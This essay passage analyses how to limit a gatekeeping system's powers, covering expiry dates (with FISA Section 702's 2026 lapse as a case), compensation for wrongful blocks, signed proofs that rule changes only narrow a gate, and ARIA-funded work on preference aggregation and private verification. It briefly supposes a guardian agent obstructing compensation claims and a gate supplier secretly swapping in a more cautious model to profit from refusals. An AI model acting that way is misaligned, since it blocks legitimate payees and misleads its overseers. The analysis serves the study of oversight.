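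The German toll law closes the largest of these gaps. It rules out any transfer, use or seizure of toll data under other laws, so a detective can't rely on a general power to seize evidence. Anyone who wants the data has to persuade parliament to amend the toll law, which is why the requests from the interior minister and the police chief became public arguments instead of routine warrants. The ban limits only what can be done with the data once it is recorded, and an ordinary majority could repeal it. A city couldn't impose such a ban on its own, because a by-law doesn't bind the national police.

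### Expiry dates

An end date on a gatekeeper's power means that supporters must find a majority to keep it, rather than critics having to find one to remove it. The date limits how long the gate lasts, and each renewal gives legislators a chance to narrow it in other ways.

The expiry dates on Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act did not curb the bulk collection of Americans' phone records until the public knew about it. Congress passed the section in 2001 to let the FBI ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005 and then extended it repeatedly. From 2006 the court read it as allowing the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011 without a public debate about that programme, which stayed secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed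 it in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the section lapsed briefly and Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 and has not returned, though investigators may still use the old power in cases that began earlier.

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search them. Congress last fully renewed Section 702 in 2024, with an end date of 20 April 2026 (Brookings, 2026). According to CyberScoop (2026), that renewal made 56 changes to the law, but two years later supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers on their effect.

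Congress then extended the deadline twice, by 10 days and then by 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). On 11 June the House of Representatives rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the section lapsed the next day. If the section had had no end date, those 218 members would have needed a repeal bill that passed both chambers and survived the president's veto. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. The deadline let them object to the person in charge of the power as well as to the power itself. It also gave others leverage, and President Trump has since tied renewal to his elections bill.

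The lapse didn't stop the collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they run out, and lawmakers say the court approved a year of surveillance in March. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) notes that the agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Companies can't simply stop cooperating, because the surveillance court ruled in 2008, on a similar clause in an earlier law, that instructions issued before a law expires remain enforceable. Once the orders run out, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. An executive order may fill the gap, since two senior Republican senators have asked the secretary of state to have one drafted if necessary.

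A city could easily make the same mistake if its by-law expires on 30 June but each department's permission to use the gate runs for a year. A department that signs on 29 June would then keep the gate for almost another year. The by-law should set a last day for verdicts as well as for new permissions.

Supporters of a power can also choose when and how to renew it. By November 2026, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to bring section 702 back before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put the extension into the annual defence bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the programme. Members could then oppose the surveillance only by voting against the whole defence budget. Congress was also short of information. The surveillance court's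 March ruling was legally due for release by 13 September, but IBTimes UK reported that it was still secret on 27 October.

Michigan Public (2026) quoted Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could reduce to zero. By that standard no protective power would ever expire, because ending one nearly always adds some risk. Anyone applying it would also count only one kind of error, like the operator who ignores most of what suppliers lose.

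### Who writes the rules and who pays for errors

An end date does little to restrain the gate between renewals. The council could also have an elected committee write the specification and set the threshold, leaving the gate office only to run the machine. The office then couldn't make the gate stricter or add rules that would bring it more staff. This works only if the office doesn't control the world model either.

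Section 702 had a version of this separation. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote the procedures for collecting and searching messages, the court had to approve them every year, and the agencies carried them out. IBTimes UK, citing *Wired*, reports that in March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law had required since 2024. The court still authorised another year of collection. Eight days later, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance on searches of Americans at 98.9%.

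Both reports may be accurate. The *New York Times* reported that the court treated narrowing the results to one American's messages as a search of that person. If the agencies did not count this as a search, the compliance rate would have excluded it. A city's log of rule changes could omit changes in the same way if the gate office decided what counted as a rule change.

Separation also helps when an operator is too lax. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that used to rest on thresholds society had accepted for nuclear and defence systems, and that this has lowered safety standards for military AI. These companies gain from a loose threshold because they sell the systems that need checking, whereas the city's gate office gains from a strict one. An independent committee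 could correct either tendency if it had its own experts, but experts borrowed from the operator would probably give it the operator's view of the risk.

Committee members may care as little about blocked suppliers as the gate office does. Making the office compensate suppliers would give it a reason to care. When the office bears only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful block, it rejects any payment with a risk above 1.0%. If it also had to pay the supplier 9 for each legitimate payment it blocked, it would bear the full loss of 10, and its threshold would rise to 9.1%, the best level for the city as a whole.

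That works only if suppliers claim compensation. If a third of them do, a wrongful block costs the office 4 on average and the threshold is 3.8%. If one in ten does, the threshold falls to 1.9%, and the gate again rejects a payment with a 2% risk that is well worth making. The council could raise the compensation to make up for missing claims, but that would encourage false ones. The money also has to come from the office's own budget, since an office that passes the bill to the city treasury has no reason to change its threshold.

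Compensation for wrongful rejections limits how strictly a gate applies its rules, but not which rules it applies. If the gate rejects a builder under a new rule about tax debts, the builder has no claim, because the gate applied the rule correctly. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on website blocking, trade mark owners must pay for each block whether or not it is justified, which discourages additions to the list rather than errors.

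### Changes that come with a proof

Most of these limits would work on a guardian agent too, though less reliably. A guardian that had to pay compensation might save money by making the claim form harder to complete, which a verifier cannot do. The larger difference is that an outsider can learn more from a verifier's rules. A guardian can go from watching four channels to watching ten without a word of its written goal changing. In a verifier with fixed code, the specification, the world model and the threshold determine every verdict, so anyone who can compare two versions of all three can see exactly what changed.

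The comparison needs a complete record, so the council could publish each version with its date and the signatures of everyone who approved it, and build the gate to run only signed versions. ARIA's May 2026 thesis describes a database that would keep every version of a specification, including abandoned ones, and could refuse any change without a valid proof. ARIA wants such a database so that many AI agents can work on the same models at once, but a city could use it to control changes to its own rules.

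For instance, the city could require a proof that a change only narrows the gate. Let B(ψ, m, τ) be the set of payments the gate rejects under specification ψ, world model m and threshold τ. A change narrows the gate if every payment it rejects afterwards is one it would have rejected before:

B(ψ′, m′, τ′) ⊆ B(ψ, m, τ)

| Proposed change | Only narrows? | A payment the gate would newly reject |
|---|---|---|
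| Exempt payments under £100 | Yes | None |
| Raise the threshold from 1% to 2% | Yes | None |
| Add firms that are late with their taxes | No | One to a builder with a tax debt and no link to sanctions |
| Add companies that sanctioned people own through relatives | No | One to the cousin's company |
| Raise the top of the risk range for long-established firms from 0.8% to 2% | No | One to any such firm at the top of the range |

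The last row shows why the test has to include the world model, since neither the rule nor the threshold changes there. If the world model stays the same, a proof that a payment met the old rule, combined with the proof that the new rule is narrower, also shows that the payment meets the new rule, so nobody has to prove that from the start.

The council could then require one signature for a change with a proof that it narrows the gate's scope, and approval from four of five parties for any other change. The gate office couldn't pass off a tax rule as a technical update, because no valid proof would exist. This eases the original dilemma by making repairs that shrink the gate quick while keeping expansion slow. But someone still has to consider the harm a narrowing change might allow. For example, if payments under £100 were exempt, a sanctioned man could collect £40,000 in just over 400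 invoices.

The test compares rules and strictness. It doesn't cover who must use the gate or what happens to a rejected payee, unless the council lists the connected departments and permitted consequences in the same signed file. It also suits formal rules much better than learned checkers. If the operator of a predictor changes "sanctioned person" to "sanctioned or high-risk person", readers can see the new wording but can't tell its effect from that alone. An auditor could run both versions on last year's 100,000 payments and find, say, that rejections rise from 1,000 to 1,400. That would reveal much of the growth in scope, but not the effect on kinds of payment that nobody made last year.

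The proof doesn't show whether a change is legitimate. In the table, the rule about the cousin's company repairs a mistake and the rule about late taxes is scope creep, yet both fail the test for the same reason. A narrower rule may also be unjust if the rule it replaced was. To decide such cases, people need a fair way to choose rules.

### What ARIA's sociotechnical projects have produced

ARIA's thesis leaves that problem to a strand of the programme called sociotechnical integration, which has three tasks. The first is to find ways for people to deliberate about acceptable risk and combine their preferences when nobody knows those preferences fully. The second is to make proofs usable across organisations, so that a regulator can rely on a proof it didn't produce and be sure it applies to the system actually in use. The third, stewardship, is to work out which institutions can keep verified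 systems accountable and open to challenge after people start using them. If the strand succeeds, specifications should come close to what the people they affect "would endorse on reflection".

In its 2024 call for this work, ARIA asked for ways to find out a society's risk curve, which plots how often people will tolerate accidents of each size. A city could use such a curve in place of a single threshold. It might accept a 1% risk of losing a £40,000 payment and a 0.01% risk of losing a £4 million one, an expected loss of £400 in each case. A published curve would fix the gate's strictness for payments of every size, so the office couldn't quietly tighten it for one supplier.

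The most directly useful result so far is about how to combine preferences. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a group consents to when each member reports how much she likes every option and which ones she finds acceptable. One co-author, Markus Brill, leads a project funded by ARIA. If the group accepted every option that enough people approve, a majority could accept something terrible for a minority, so the paper defines a minority veto. A coalition S among n voters can block an option if none of its members approves it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − |S|/n of the options to it.

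Suppose 100 delegates, 25 of them small suppliers, consider ten possible extensions to the city's gate. The suppliers can block an extension if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer at least eight of the ten options to it. If they agree on which two extensions are worst, they can rule out both, even if the other 75 delegates want them. The method identifies the coalition that blocked each option. In tests on five datasets, including political elections and ethical evaluations of AI, methods that did not guarantee one of the protections in theory also violated it in practice.

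The veto depends on who writes the list of options. If the gate office adds ten extensions that the suppliers like even less, the list grows to twenty, and the suppliers can block an extension only if they prefer at least sixteen options to it. They prefer at most nine to the one they could block before, so they can no longer block it. Dong and colleagues recommend a variant in which a minority's blocking power depends on how many people approve the option it challenges. That might make adding extensions less effective, because few people would approve them, but the delegates would still need a neutral way to draw up the list. The method also determines only which options are permissible, and somebody else chooses among them.

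Secrecy is the main obstacle to trust between organisations. A supplier may refuse to publish its world model, and the city may worry that a fully public rule shows criminals what to avoid. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which ARIA's programme helped to fund, shows how the owner of a confidential system can prove that the system meets a specification without revealing the system itself. The paper leaves open how much a public specification reveals about the secret system.

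*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for neural networks, proving that small changes to an input, such as a typing error, won't change the network's answer. The owner first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that reveals nothing about the network but that no other network can match. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof takes five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. An earlier system for proving fairness could handle only about 100 parameters. Large language models have billions, so such proofs are still far out of reach for a checker like Scientist AI.

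For the city, the commitment may be the most valuable part. Other researchers have worked on proving that a particular answer came from a committed network. If the gate's supplier had to provide such a proof with each verdict, it couldn't secretly swap in a more cautious world model to earn more from refusals, though the proof still wouldn't show that the original model was fair.

The leaders of two other projects have worked on the operator's side of the problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe co-wrote, argues that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's, so AI systems and institutions need to be aligned together. Cullen O'Keefe's project is on law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* traces his proposal to the law of agency, which assumes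 that people who act for others must still obey the law, so that employers can't profit from illegal acts done on their behalf. An AI built on this principle might refuse to enforce an unlawful rule against the mayor's critics, but the principle would not stop it from enforcing a lawful rule against tax debtors.

Work on stewardship has produced the fewest results, partly because ARIA changed its plans. In its 2024 call, ARIA imagined that the non-profit it planned to fund for machine-learning work would write some of the projects' results into its by-laws. Teams would also test the non-profit's governance for weaknesses. ARIA then cancelled the award, so the governance work lost its first intended user. A second phase, with £1 million to study how these systems affect society, was due to open for applications around late 2026. ARIA's funding page lists an open call for cybersecurity projects,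 but none for that study.
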